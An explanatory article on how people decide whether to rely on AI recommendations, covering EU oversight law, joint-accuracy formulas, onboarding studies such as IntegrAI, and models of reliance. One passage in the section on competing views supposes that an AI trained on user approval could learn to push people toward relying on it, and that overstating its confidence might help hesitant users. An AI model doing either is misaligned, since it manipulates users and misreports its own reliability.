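# Humans as final decision-makers who choose whether to rely on AI advice

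## What it means for a person to decide whether to rely on an AI

In AI-assisted decision-making, an AI system recommends an answer and a person makes the final decision by accepting or rejecting it. Dermatologists work this way with software that classifies skin lesions, and judges do so with programs that estimate the chance of reoffending. The quality of the decisions depends on both the advice and how well the person tells good advice from bad. Even if a hospital buys very accurate software, its doctors can make worse decisions than the software would have made alone if they reject correct recommendations.

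### The setting, step by step

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, describe the arrangement as a repeating cycle. In each case, the AI suggests an action, which may be wrong, and the person decides what to do. The outcome brings a reward or penalty that depends on what the person did, what the best action would have been, and other burdens such as time spent. Their example is a doctor who chooses which patients to enroll in an expensive support program after they leave the hospital. The software predicts whether a patient will be readmitted, the doctor decides whether to enroll the patient, and in the following weeks the patient comes back or stays well. After many such cases, the doctor knows roughly where the software is dependable and uses that knowledge with the next patient.

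Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, write the setting as an equation. The AI receives an input X and sends a message A, which may contain a bare prediction or a prediction with an explanation. The person sees A along with their own view of the case, Z. The two views can differ, since a doctor may learn things at the bedside that never enter the record. The final decision M is then

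$$M(Z,A)=\begin{cases}\pi(X) & \text{if } r(Z,A)=1\\ h(Z,A) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here π(X) is the AI's answer, h is the answer the person would give, and r is the person's reliance policy, a rule that equals 1 when they go with the AI. Few people could state their own policy. Both h and r depend on the AI's message A, so advice can shift a person's own answer even when they turn the recommendation down. As Mozannar and colleagues point out, people are more likely to trust a message from an AI they believe to be accurate than the same message from one they know to be error-prone. The policy therefore depends on what the person has learned about this particular AI, and it can go out of date when the AI changes.

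In an alternative design, called learning to defer, a trained model decides for each case whether to use the human's answer or the AI's. In a screening clinic, for example, the model would settle some scans and send the rest to a radiologist, who would never see the scans the model kept. Both designs have nearly the same objective, which is to give each case to whichever party is more likely to get it right. But in learning to defer the designer fits r to data, whereas when a person decides, the designer has to teach that person a good r or work around a bad one.

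### Why people keep the decision

Law is part of the reason people in the European Union still route cases even when a model could do it. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 25, 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts that require such processing, laws that authorize it, and explicit consent.

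The article may change. The digital-rights network EDRi (2026) describes it as a prohibition with limited exceptions and warns that the European Commission has proposed moving away from that structure. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) found that an early compromise text in the Council, where the member states negotiate, appeared to drop the change. On October 21, the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced an agreed negotiating position on the wider package. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that talks with the European Parliament come next. The original wording applies until those talks produce a new regulation.

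Article 14 of the EU's AI Act makes human oversight a design requirement for high-risk AI systems, which include those used in hiring, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must supply these systems in a form that lets the people overseeing them understand their capacities and limits, interpret their output correctly, and "disregard, override or reverse" that output in any particular situation. The article requires that a human be able to step in, but it does not reserve every decision for a human. It is stricter about remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, although EU or national law can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

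None of these duties applies yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation, in force since July 27, 2026, moved the date to December 2, 2027, the National Law Review reports. For AI inside products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, confirms that the new schedule governs the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, the second of which contains Article 14.

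Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output automatically, which can weaken the oversight itself. This is a modest requirement. The legal analysis *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the Act concentrates on providers and so does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, an on-screen warning may do little for a clerk who has ninety seconds per file.

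Accountability would remain a reason to give people the final decision even if the law changed. Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) note in *Beyond AI advice* that a human expert, unlike an algorithm, can answer legally and ethically for a decision, and that society broadly expects people to check what AI systems produce. They also see a paradox in giving people the last word, because it preserves their formal authority while steady exposure to advice may erode the skills that made that authority worth having. A doctor who approves whatever the software proposes is still formally accountable but contributes very little to the decision.

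A person making the final decision may also notice when the model starts to fail because conditions have changed since its training data were collected. Mozannar and colleagues argue that this person can adapt to new conditions, catch unexpected errors, and sometimes has information that the AI lacked. This is an advantage over learning to defer, where the routing model can also become outdated. But a person can miss changes too, as the readmission example shows. The doctor's software is 95% accurate, and after a year she has concluded that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then releases a version that is 98% accurate but makes its errors on elderly patients. Because the doctor doesn't know that anything has changed, some of her elderly patients may get the wrong care.

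### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an attitude, an expectation that the system will help in an uncertain situation, while reliance is the behavior of acting on its advice. Everyday speech does not distinguish the two, and neither did much early research. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, stress that a person may distrust a system and still have to rely on it. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, add that people rely on AI to save time or reduce their workload, whatever they think of its quality. A questionnaire about trust is therefore a poor guide to whether someone will follow the next recommendation.

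Overreliance means following advice that is wrong, as when a programmer accepts generated code that contains a security hole. Underreliance means rejecting advice that is right and would have corrected an error. Both terms classify a decision by how it turned out, which can be harsh, because someone who accepts a recommendation with a 90% chance of being right has chosen reasonably even if it turns out to be wrong. Both terms also apply only where there is a right answer. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that overreliance is much harder to detect when people consult a chatbot about a career or a moral dilemma, where no benchmark exists.

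If a radiologist and the software both report a tumor, her report isn't evidence that she relied on the software, because she might have written it anyway. To measure reliance, researchers usually ask for the person's own answer, show the advice, and then allow a revision. Of the 22 experimental papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this kind of sequential procedure, and only 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). In many workplaces, however, people see the advice from the start.

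An AI is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 80% of the answers it marks as 80% certain are correct. A confidence figure is often the only clue a person has to whether a particular recommendation is right, so a badly calibrated one misleads them when they need help. But good calibration is not enough. An AI that is right 80% of the time and labels every answer "80%" is perfectly calibrated, yet the label doesn't help the person find the 20% of answers that are wrong.

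### Joint accuracy

Joint accuracy is how often the final decision is right when the person decides with the AI's advice. Berger and colleagues derive it from four numbers. Two are the accuracies of the parties on their own, p_H for the human and p_A for the AI. The hit rate, H, is how often a person who was wrong accepts correct advice. The false-alarm rate, F, is how often a person who was right accepts wrong advice. Then

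$$\text{joint accuracy} = p_H\,p_A + p_H(1-p_A)(1-F) + (1-p_H)\,p_A\,H$$

The first term covers cases that both the person and the AI get right. The second covers cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person kept their answer. The third covers cases where the person was wrong and switched to the AI's correct answer. The formula assumes that people never change an answer that the AI agrees with. It also assumes that errors are independent, meaning that the AI is no more likely to be wrong on cases the person gets wrong.

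Suppose the person is right on 70 of 100 cases and the AI on 80. If both are right on 56, then only the person is right on 14, only the AI is right on 24, and both are wrong on 6. Advice can change the result only in the 38 cases where exactly one of them is right.

| How the person treats advice | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores it always | 0 | 0 | 0.70 |
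| Sorts it weakly | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.788 |
| Accepts it always | 1 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Sorts it fairly well | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.85 |
| Sorts it perfectly | 1 | 0 | 0.94 |

With a hit rate of 0.6 and a false-alarm rate of 0.4, the person gets 56 + 8.4 + 14.4 = 78.8 cases right, which is clearly better than working alone but slightly worse than always following the AI. Raising the hit rate to 0.8 and cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.3 gives 56 + 9.8 + 19.2 = 85. Perfect discrimination would give 94, because neither the person nor the AI has the right answer in the other 6 cases.

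With these accuracies, the formula simplifies to a joint accuracy of 0.70 + 0.24H − 0.14F. If a person accepts advice at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, H equals F, and joint accuracy lies between 0.70 and 0.80, so it never exceeds the AI's own accuracy. The pair can outperform the AI only if H is well above F. For example, when the false-alarm rate F is 0.4, the hit rate H must exceed 0.65.

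The person's general readiness to take advice matters too. Berger and colleagues separate it from discrimination using signal detection theory, a standard method for measuring how well an observer tells a signal from noise. Discrimination is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where H is the hit rate, F is the false-alarm rate, and z converts a rate into standard deviations on a bell curve. The weak sorter in the table has a d′ of about 0.5, and the fairly good one about 1.4. If the weak sorter became much readier to accept advice but no better at judging it, with a hit rate of about 0.90 and a false-alarm rate of about 0.77, joint accuracy would rise to roughly 0.81, a little above the AI alone. Leaning toward acceptance helps when the AI is more accurate than the person, though it greatly increases overreliance, and it can do harm when the person is more accurate.

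In practice, the person's errors and the AI's are unlikely to be independent, since a blurred scan is hard for both. If their accuracies stay at 0.7 and 0.8 but both fail together on 12 cases in 100 instead of 6, the AI can correct the person in only 18 cases. The ceiling then falls from 0.94 to 0.88, and the fairly good sorter drops from 0.85 to 0.82. Berger and colleagues assumed independence for simplicity, but in their own data people's unaided answers tended to resemble the AI's on the cases the AI got wrong, so the formula probably overstates the pair's accuracy somewhat. It also counts all errors equally, which would not suit a clinic that fears missed cancers more than needless biopsies.

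### Four views, and what divides them

There are four broad views of how to make AI advice work when a person has the final say. One is to teach people, before they start, where the AI is strong and where it is weak, so that they choose better when to rely on it. Another is to adapt the AI to people's existing habits, so that its advice is as useful as possible to those who will receive it. A third, more drastic proposal is to have a trained model or a fixed rule, rather than the person, decide whose answer stands, for instance by collecting the human and AI answers independently and combining them. The fourth is to remove the incentive that an AI adviser has to influence the person's choice when its reward depends on what the person does.

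Evidence could settle much of the disagreement. If people cannot learn to tell good advice from bad, teaching them will help little, and the argument for taking the choice away from them gets stronger. Fitting the AI to people's habits works only if those habits stay the same once the AI has changed. It also raises a question about honesty, because hesitant users might make their best decisions when the AI overstates its confidence. How much the incentives matter in practice depends on whether AI systems trained on users' approval learn to make people rely on them more.

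## The case for teaching people when to rely

Supporters of teaching leave the AI as it is and try to correct the person's understanding of it. They reason that a doctor who follows bad recommendations and rejects good ones is probably mistaken about where the software is strong, and that training before she starts using it could correct this. Mozannar and colleagues proposed a way to do this in 2021. They argue that it is practical because a hospital can give every doctor the same software and train each new arrival to use it in light of their own abilities. They also argue that explaining individual recommendations is no substitute for this training. An explanation may show why the software flagged a scan, but the doctor still has to judge whether she or the software is more likely to be right about scans of that kind.

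Doctors could learn from experience when to rely on AI advice, but only if they find out how their cases turned out. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people answered reasoning questions, discussed five of them with a chatbot, and then answered those five again. The chatbot always argued for the right answer with some participants and for the wrong answer with others. Participants who saw the correct answer after each conversation followed the reliable chatbot 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21% of the time. Without that feedback, the unreliable chatbot persuaded people 48% of the time, compared with 38% for the reliable one. Many jobs offer no such feedback, or offer it months later. A training course can provide it immediately, because its designers pick cases with known answers.

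### Teaching by example

To choose which cases to teach, a designer needs a theory of how people generalize from them. Mozannar and colleagues assume that a person's reliance policy, which they call a "rejector", has two parts. One is a prior, the habit the person brings to the job. The other is a memory of the training examples, which takes over whenever a new case resembles one of them:

$$r(Z,A)=\begin{cases}\text{vote}(B(Z)) & \text{if } B(Z)\neq\varnothing\\ g_0(Z,A) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

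Here g₀ is the prior, which might be "use the AI whenever I'm quite likely to be wrong". B(Z) is the set of training examples similar enough to the present case to count in the vote, with closer matches weighted more heavily. Machine-learning researchers call this a nearest-neighbor rule, and some research in cognitive science suggests that people do decide by recalling similar past experiences. Each example has a radius, which is how broadly the person generalizes from it. A trainee who sees the software miss a tumor in a blurred scan might stop trusting it on blurred scans, or on all scans. In this model, training is assumed to change only when people use the AI, not how good they are at the task itself, which fits experienced professionals better than beginners.

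The designer also needs a set of cases with known answers and an estimate of how often people get each one wrong. From these, an algorithm works out for each case whether the person or the AI is more likely to be right. It then builds the course greedily. At each step it tries every remaining case with every possible radius and adds the pair that would most reduce the errors of a person who learns as the model assumes.

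A consistency constraint keeps the lessons coherent. Within an example's radius, at least a set share of the cases must call for the same choice between person and AI. If that share is 100%, the lesson has no exceptions in the teaching data, and the greedy method comes with a mathematical guarantee:

$$L(D_m)\le\left(1-\tfrac{1}{e}\right)L(D^*)+\tfrac{1}{e}\,L(\varnothing)$$

L is the number of errors that remain after teaching, D_m is the chosen set of examples, D* is the best possible set, and ∅ means no teaching at all. The chosen examples therefore achieve at least 63% of the improvement that the best set could. The guarantee holds for an idealized learner, but real people may generalize differently.

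In simulations, the benefit of teaching depended heavily on what the designer knew about the learner. With 30 examples and full information, the simulated learner's accuracy was 6.4 percentage points below the best achievable. The gap was 6.9 points when the designer didn't know the learner's prior, but 13.5 when the designer didn't know which cases the learner tended to get wrong. With no teaching, it was 16.7. Designing good lessons therefore requires data about people's errors as well as the AI's.

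In each lesson, the trainee answers a question and then sees the correct answer, the AI's answer and a recommendation about whether to use the AI. The trainee then sees two contrasting examples, one just inside the region where the lesson applies and one just outside it, where the opposite choice is better. Finally, the trainee writes down a rule in their own words.

Mozannar and colleagues tried this on crowd workers who answered questions about Wikipedia passages from the HotpotQA dataset. The real question-answering model they examined had only a few small areas of weakness, so they simulated an AI that was always right on some of 11 topics, which included soccer, politics and music, and always wrong on the others. Fifty workers studied nine examples and then answered 15 questions, and could hand any question to the AI without seeing its answer. Another 50 learned from examples chosen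 with LIME, a standard tool for explaining predictions. A further 50 had no training but could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

Of the 50 workers who had the new training, 25 wrote down the right lessons, which took the form "the AI is good at this topic" or "bad at that one". Another 14 wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or about the type of question, and 11 wrote irrelevant ones. Only 14 of the 50 in the LIME group got the lessons right. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 100 by how many words it shared with the correct answer. Workers with the right lessons averaged 62.8, and those without them 53.5. The lessons may not have caused this difference, because workers who drew the right ones may have been more careful to begin with.

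Overall, trained workers scored 58.2 and untrained workers 57.6, although the untrained workers had the advantage of seeing the AI's answers. Training made people better at recognizing questions they should answer themselves, and they scored 67.6 on those, compared with 57.6 for the untrained group. But they did worse than the untrained group on the questions they handed to the AI, scoring 50.7 compared with 57.8. Even workers who had written the right lessons scored only 53.4 on those questions. If they had followed their lessons, they would have scored close to 100 on the topics they had studied, because the AI never made a mistake on the topics it was good at.

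### Rules that an algorithm finds and describes

Half the workers had failed to put the lesson into words, so the obvious next step was to do it for them. *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023) introduced IntegrAI, an algorithm that finds groups of cases where people rely on the AI badly and describes each group in plain language.

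Before any training, the researchers record people's answers without the AI, and then how often they press a "Use AI" button when its advice is available. In a study with road images, 25 participants supplied this data for 400 images. The researchers then trained a statistical model on it to estimate what people would have done on the rest, so most of the "human" data came from a model.

IntegrAI uses these data to look for regions, or groups of similar cases, where a simple rule would improve on people's habits. It measures the improvement with a gain function:

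$$G(N)=\sum_{i\in N}\Big[\,l\big(y_i,H_{R_0}(x_i,a_i)\big)-l\big(y_i,H_{\hat R}(x_i,a_i)\big)\Big]$$

N is the region, and the loss l is 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The first term is the person's loss under their existing habits, R₀, and the second is their loss if they follow the new rule. The gain is the number of errors the rule would remove. Suppose people now get 30 of 100 night-time images wrong and would get 22 wrong if they always used the AI at night. The gain is 8. If people already used the AI for all those images, the gain would be 0, however accurate the AI was, and teaching them the rule would waste their time.

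IntegrAI finds regions by measuring how similar cases are. A neural network converts each case into a list of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar cases lie close together. For images, the researchers used CLIP, a network that places pictures and text in the same space, hoping that nearby pictures would also share a description. Each region has a center, a radius and weights that determine which dimensions count most. The search adjusts these to maximize the gain, with penalties if the region is too small or too large, or if the right decision about using the AI varies too much among its cases. IntegrAI adds one region at a time and keeps only those whose gain passes a minimum.

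A language model then writes the description from captions of 15 cases inside the region and five outside, summarizing what sets the first group apart. IntegrAI next searches for two counterexamples, the outside case that best matches the summary and the inside case that matches it worst. It adds both to the lists and asks for a new summary. In one example, the region consisted of empty highways at night. The first summary covered the highway, the darkness and the weather but not the missing cars, because captions rarely describe what is absent. The search found a busy city street at night as a counterexample, and two rounds later the summary described an uncongested highway.

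Trainees first read a "human-AI card" with basic facts about the AI and the average accuracy of both the AI and people. In each lesson, they answer one case from a region and learn whether they and the AI were right. They then see a description of the region, a recommendation to use or ignore the AI, human and AI accuracy in the region, and a gallery of similar cases. At the end, trainees repeat the lessons they got wrong. The system can also display the recommendations while people make real decisions.

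### Two user studies with different results

Mozannar and colleagues tested IntegrAI on two tasks. In one, participants judged whether a blurred road image contained a traffic light, with help from an image-recognition model. In the other, they answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test covering 57 academic and professional subjects, with help from GPT-3.5, the language model then behind ChatGPT. GPT-3.5 gave a one-sentence explanation with each answer. About 50 people took part in each condition.

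| Condition | Accuracy, traffic lights | Accuracy, MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no onboarding | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, onboarding | 82.6% | 74.4% |
| People with AI, onboarding and recommendations | 79.9% | 73.7% |
| People with AI, recommendations only | 81.4% | 69.8% |
| People with AI, simpler onboarding | 80.4% | not tested |

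On the traffic lights, onboarding raised accuracy by 5.4 points, a statistically significant gain after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.042). Trained participants also did better than either people or the AI alone, which is the goal of joint decision-making. They decided faster too, taking 5.9 seconds per image compared with 7.8.

It is less clear that the rules caused the improvement. The simpler onboarding gave people practice and feedback on regions from an older method, without describing those regions. Its gain was not significant, from which the researchers infer that full onboarding did more than familiarize people with the task. But the two groups differed by only 2.2 points, with standard errors of 1.3 and 1.4, so the difference could easily be chance. The descriptions were also vague. One of the ten regions was described as "various scenes of city streets and highways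 with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which would fit almost any road image. When the researchers planted known regions in simulated data for this task, the regions that IntegrAI found matched them barely better than chance. Practice with feedback may explain much of the improvement, perhaps because it made people more willing to use the AI. Trained participants pressed the "Use AI" button on 25.5% of images, compared with 16.5% for untrained participants.

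Onboarding had no effect on MMLU. When people received recommendations without onboarding, their accuracy fell from 75.0% to 69.8% and they took about six seconds longer per question. The fall in accuracy wasn't statistically significant (corrected p = 0.101), but it gives no reason to think that the recommendations helped.

### Why the lessons failed on MMLU

Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. GPT-3.5 was about 20 points more accurate than the participants, and its explanations often contained signs of uncertainty, such as a note that a question lacked necessary information. Participants without onboarding could use those signs too, and they had also read the human-AI card. Accuracy could still have been higher. If the errors of the people and the AI were independent, choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have given a joint accuracy of about 87%.

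Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, looked for the failure step by step. They began with whether GPT-3.5's errors formed patterns worth teaching at all, which they judged by two measures:

$$\text{coverage}=\frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{all of the model's errors}}\qquad\text{error ratio}=\frac{\text{errors in the group}}{\text{correct answers in the group}}$$

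A pattern with low coverage accounts for too few errors to be worth remembering, and if its error ratio is low, teaching it would steer people away from answers that are mostly right. Stringham and colleagues set the minimum error ratio at 0.5, meaning that the model gets at least one in three questions wrong. They found patterns worth teaching for GPT-3.5 in both mathematics and health. All the mathematics subjects in MMLU met the minimum, as did two health subjects that accounted for 37% of the model's errors in that field.

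Stringham and colleagues then tested whether automatic methods could find such patterns, using a five-point scale for how closely each description matched a known pattern. On GPT-3.5's errors in MMLU mathematics, IntegrAI scored 2.4. A much simpler method, which gave GPT-4o all the failed questions and asked what they had in common, scored 4.5. The comparison is a little unfair to IntegrAI because it looks for cases where people and the AI differ, and the researchers had to adapt it to look for AI failures alone. Even so, descriptions that scored below 3 were generally too inaccurate to be useful for teaching.

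Finally, Stringham and colleagues questioned whether joint accuracy is a good measure of teaching. A person may correctly suspect that the AI is wrong about a statistics problem and still be unable to solve it. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI on each of 20 MMLU questions, taught them IntegrAI's descriptions from the 2023 study, and asked again. Eighteen of the 20 got better at predicting when the AI would fail, and the average effect was large. The true effect may be smaller, because the study had no comparison group that saw the questions twice without teaching, and its participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. But the results suggest that even these imperfect descriptions taught people something, and that participants in the original study may have lacked the knowledge to use it.

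The lessons also made people worse at predicting failures on some topics. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% on questions about global facts, but fell from 64% to 12% on moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% on machine learning. People seem to have applied the descriptions to questions they didn't fit. Even an easily remembered rule, such as "don't use the AI for quantitative questions", requires people to decide which questions count as quantitative.

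Better models may leave less to teach. GPT-3.5 is now several generations out of date, and Stringham and colleagues compared it with its 2024 successor, GPT-4o, on school mathematics problems sorted by the skill they required. GPT-3.5 had five skills that met the standard for teaching, and they covered 38% of its errors. GPT-4o had only one, which covered 11%, so a user who had learned that pattern perfectly would have had no warning of the other 89%. Progress doesn't always reduce the number of patterns, since two of the three Claude 3 models tested had seven each, and other ways of grouping the problems might reveal more. But GPT-4o has also been overtaken, and a course for a model that rarely fails would have to teach people to spot rare errors, often on questions they couldn't answer themselves.

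### Guidelines, cards and descriptions of behavior

Developers can also inform users without an algorithm. The most direct way is for experts to write guidelines on when to use the AI, but Mozannar and colleagues note that there is no standard method for writing them. Experts could start from the lessons that trainees write during exemplar teaching.

Another option is a model card, a short document in which developers describe a model's training data, purpose and measured performance. The human-AI card in the IntegrAI studies also included people's accuracy. For the traffic-light task, it listed the AI's accuracy as 90% on images with more than five traffic lights, 62% on images with one to four, and 86% on images with none. These figures are hard to use, because a person who knew how many traffic lights the image contained wouldn't need the AI. Users have to infer from them that the AI often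 misses a light when there are only a few. The studies don't show whether the card helped, because every participant received it.

Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023), in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, tested short statements about specific weaknesses, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance". Participants saw a statement only when their current case belonged to a weak group. The researchers think a good description should be simple, concern common or serious errors, and help people decide what to do instead. They see such warnings as a useful stopgap while developers work on the underlying faults, since attempts to fix one weakness often create others.

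Their experiment had 225 participants, who classified hotel reviews as genuine or fake, satellite images by type of landscape, or photographs of birds by species. The simulated AI was right on 95% of ordinary cases, but on only 40% of cases in one weak group and 20% in another. People who had both the AI and the descriptions were significantly more accurate than people without any AI on the reviews and the birds, and on the birds they also did better than the AI alone. On the satellite images, where people were already about 90% accurate, nothing made a significant difference. Adding the descriptions to the AI did not significantly improve people's overall accuracy in any of the three tasks, and that is the comparison that matters most for teaching.

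Warnings seem to help when people know a better way to decide than following the AI. Participants could distinguish two similar woodpeckers fairly well by themselves but did worse when the AI gave them a wrong answer, and a warning brought their accuracy back up. On the reviews, warnings about the groups where the AI was weak made no significant difference, probably because people knew of no better way to spot a fake. But a review is either genuine or fake, so when the AI is right only 20% of the time, doing the opposite of what it recommends would be right 80% of the time. Few people seem to have thought of this, and a description that spelled it out might have worked better.

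General courses on AI instead teach habits that apply to any model. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) reports that a two-hour workshop changed how middle-school students used a language model on a science task, at least in the short term. Students who hadn't taken the workshop had trouble choosing good prompts and challenging unsatisfactory answers. Such habits should remain useful when models change, but users can't learn from them where the model they are using is likely to fail.

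### Keeping the lessons up to date

The studies of exemplar teaching and IntegrAI tested crowd workers soon after training, so they don't show whether people remember the lessons a month later, or whether experienced professionals would learn as much. Trainees must also trust whoever designs the course. Mozannar and colleagues warn that a designer who fabricated the AI's answers during training could teach workers to rely on it even in situations where it performs badly.

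Even an accurate course can go out of date when a new version of the AI makes different errors, as the readmission software did. Cabrera and colleagues suggest issuing new descriptions with each version of a model, which takes fairly little work because developers need only measure the new version's accuracy on each group of cases. IntegrAI's rules take more work to maintain. They depend on how often people are wrong and when they already use the AI, so a new version may require collecting data again from people who haven't had the training. A change of users may also require new data, since a rule that helps a junior doctor may be wrong for a specialist who outperforms the software on the same cases.

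## How people's decisions to rely on advice are modelled

To look for teaching regions, IntegrAI first had to estimate when people would use the AI on images they had never seen. It did this with a reliance model, a mathematical description of a person's reliance policy. A good reliance model lets a designer predict how people will respond to an AI before anyone has worked with it. The simplest models assume that people weigh advantages and disadvantages without error. Others assume less about people but need more data about them.

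### Accepting when checking isn't worth the effort

*Is the Most Accurate AI the Best Teammate?* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2021) models a person who sees a recommendation with a stated confidence, p, and either accepts it or ignores it and solves the task alone. A correct decision earns 1 point and a mistake loses β points, where β is at least 1. Solving the task alone also deducts λ points for time and effort, whether or not the answer is right. When working alone, the person is right with probability a.

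On average, accepting is worth p − (1 − p)β and solving is worth a − (1 − a)β − λ. A rational person accepts when

$$p-(1-p)\beta\;\ge\;a-(1-a)\beta-\lambda$$

Collecting terms gives (1 + β)p − β ≥ (1 + β)a − β − λ. Adding β to both sides and dividing by 1 + β leaves

$$p\;\ge\;a-\frac{\lambda}{1+\beta}$$

Suppose a doctor never makes a mistake (a = 1), and loses half a point for solving a case herself (λ = 0.5) and one point for an error (β = 1). Her threshold is 1 − 0.5/2 = 0.75. At that confidence, accepting is worth 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 points, and solving is worth 1 − 0.5 = 0.5. She would therefore accept a recommendation with a one-in-four chance of being wrong, because solving the case herself would not improve her score. If she lost four points for an error, her threshold would rise to 0.9. If she still lost one point for an error but were right only 70% of the time, it would fall to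 0.45. She would then accept every recommendation from an AI that chooses between two answers, since its confidence in the answer it picks is never below 0.5.

Bansal and colleagues chose values for a, λ and β and calculated what would follow, rather than fitting the rule to anyone's behavior. Under the rule, the person is equally accurate on every case and takes the AI's stated confidence at face value. Past outcomes don't affect the person's decisions, so a doctor who has just watched the software fail would treat its next recommendation exactly as before.

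### Whether people move, and how far

Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022), in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration*, trained a model on about 7,900 responses from 246 crowd workers to predict how people respond to advice, without assuming that they calculate. Participants dated paintings, recognized American cities from photographs, looked for sarcasm in Reddit comments, and guessed people's incomes from census data. They marked each answer on a slider running from certainty in one option to certainty in the other, saw the advice as a marker on the same slider, and could then change their answer. The advice was presented as coming from an AI but was the average answer of earlier participants. Participants knew that it was about 80% accurate, but never learned whether a particular answer was right.

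People moved their answer about half the time, ranging from 35% of responses on sarcasm to 56% on cities. The researchers therefore split the prediction into activation, which is whether a person moves at all, and integration, which is how far they move if they do:

$$r_2=\begin{cases}r_1+\Delta(x) & \text{with probability } A(x)\\ r_1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Here r₁ and r₂ are the slider's positions before and after the advice, on a scale from −1 to 1. A(x) is the probability of activation and Δ(x) is the predicted shift. A small neural network calculates each from the same 12 features, x, which describe the person's first answer, the advice, and personal details such as age and sex.

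Both networks did reasonably well on participants who were not in the training data. The activation network had a ROC-AUC above 0.81. Given one response that a person changed and one that a person left alone, it assigned the higher probability of change to the changed one about 81% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The integration network had an R² of 0.73, so it accounted for 73% of the variation in how far people moved their responses. Its typical error was 0.25, out of a possible 2. The R² covers only the responses that people changed, so it overstates how well the whole model predicts final answers.

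Activation is also broader than reliance. A person who becomes surer of an answer because the AI agrees counts as activated, even though their decision stays the same. Participants got no feedback, so the data can't show how people's responses change as they learn about an AI.

### How sure the person feels

In the rational threshold, how sure the person feels about the case at hand makes no difference. Mahmood, Lu and Yin, in *Designing Behavior-Aware AI to Improve the Human-AI Team Performance*, proposed a rule based on exactly that. The person keeps their own answer when their confidence is above a threshold, τ, and otherwise takes the AI's. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026), in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!*, kept the threshold but made the response below it a matter of chance:

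$$\text{decision}=\begin{cases}\text{own answer} & \text{if } C>\tau\\ \text{AI's answer with probability } r,\text{ otherwise own answer} & \text{if } C\le\tau\end{cases}$$

$$r=1-(\text{share of cases with } C>\tau \text{ on which the AI disagrees with the person})$$

C is the person's confidence in their own answer. People can't easily judge an AI on cases that puzzle them, so in this model they judge it by how often it agrees with them when they feel sure. Suppose a doctor feels sure about 60 scans in 100 but is wrong about 12 of those 60. Software that made no mistakes would disagree with her on those 12, so r would be 1 − 12/60 = 0.8, and she would follow it on 80% of the scans that puzzled her. Software that repeated her 12 mistakes would have an r of 1. Being right when the person is confidently wrong can therefore make them follow an AI less often when they are unsure, which creates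 a dilemma for anyone training an AI to suit such a person.

Earlier experiments support the general idea that disagreement lowers people's trust in an AI more when they feel sure of themselves. The exact formula has much less support, because Amin and colleagues did not estimate r from people taking advice. They collected 4,644 labels for 500 pictures of dogs and everyday objects, and used agreement among the labelers as a proxy for confidence. They then drew each person's threshold at random between 0.6 and 0.8 and simulated the decisions. Real reliance might fall faster or more slowly than disagreement rises. The formula also assumes that people who feel sure never change their minds, however confident the AI is.

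### Inferring a policy that nobody can see

The models of Vodrahalli and Amin both require the person's own answer. Where people see the advice from the start, that answer is missing, and reliance looks the same as agreement. Tejeda, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *AI-Assisted Decision-making*, found a way to separate the two statistically. Sixty participants sorted distorted photographs into 16 categories, with AI advice on three-quarters of the images and none on the rest. The unaided answers allowed the researchers to estimate θ, the probability that a particular person would get a particular image right alone:

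$$\log\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}=m\,u-d$$

This is an item-response model, of the kind used to score school tests. The person's ability is u, the image's difficulty is d, and m measures how sharply the image separates able people from less able ones. If q is the probability that a person switches to the AI's answer when it differs from their own, then on images the AI gets right

$$P(\text{final answer correct})=\theta+(1-\theta)\,q$$

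For example, if similar people get 60% of such images right alone and 80% with correct advice, then 0.8 = 0.6 + 0.4q, so q = 0.5. The average of q over cases where the person is wrong and the AI is right is the hit rate in the joint-accuracy formula.

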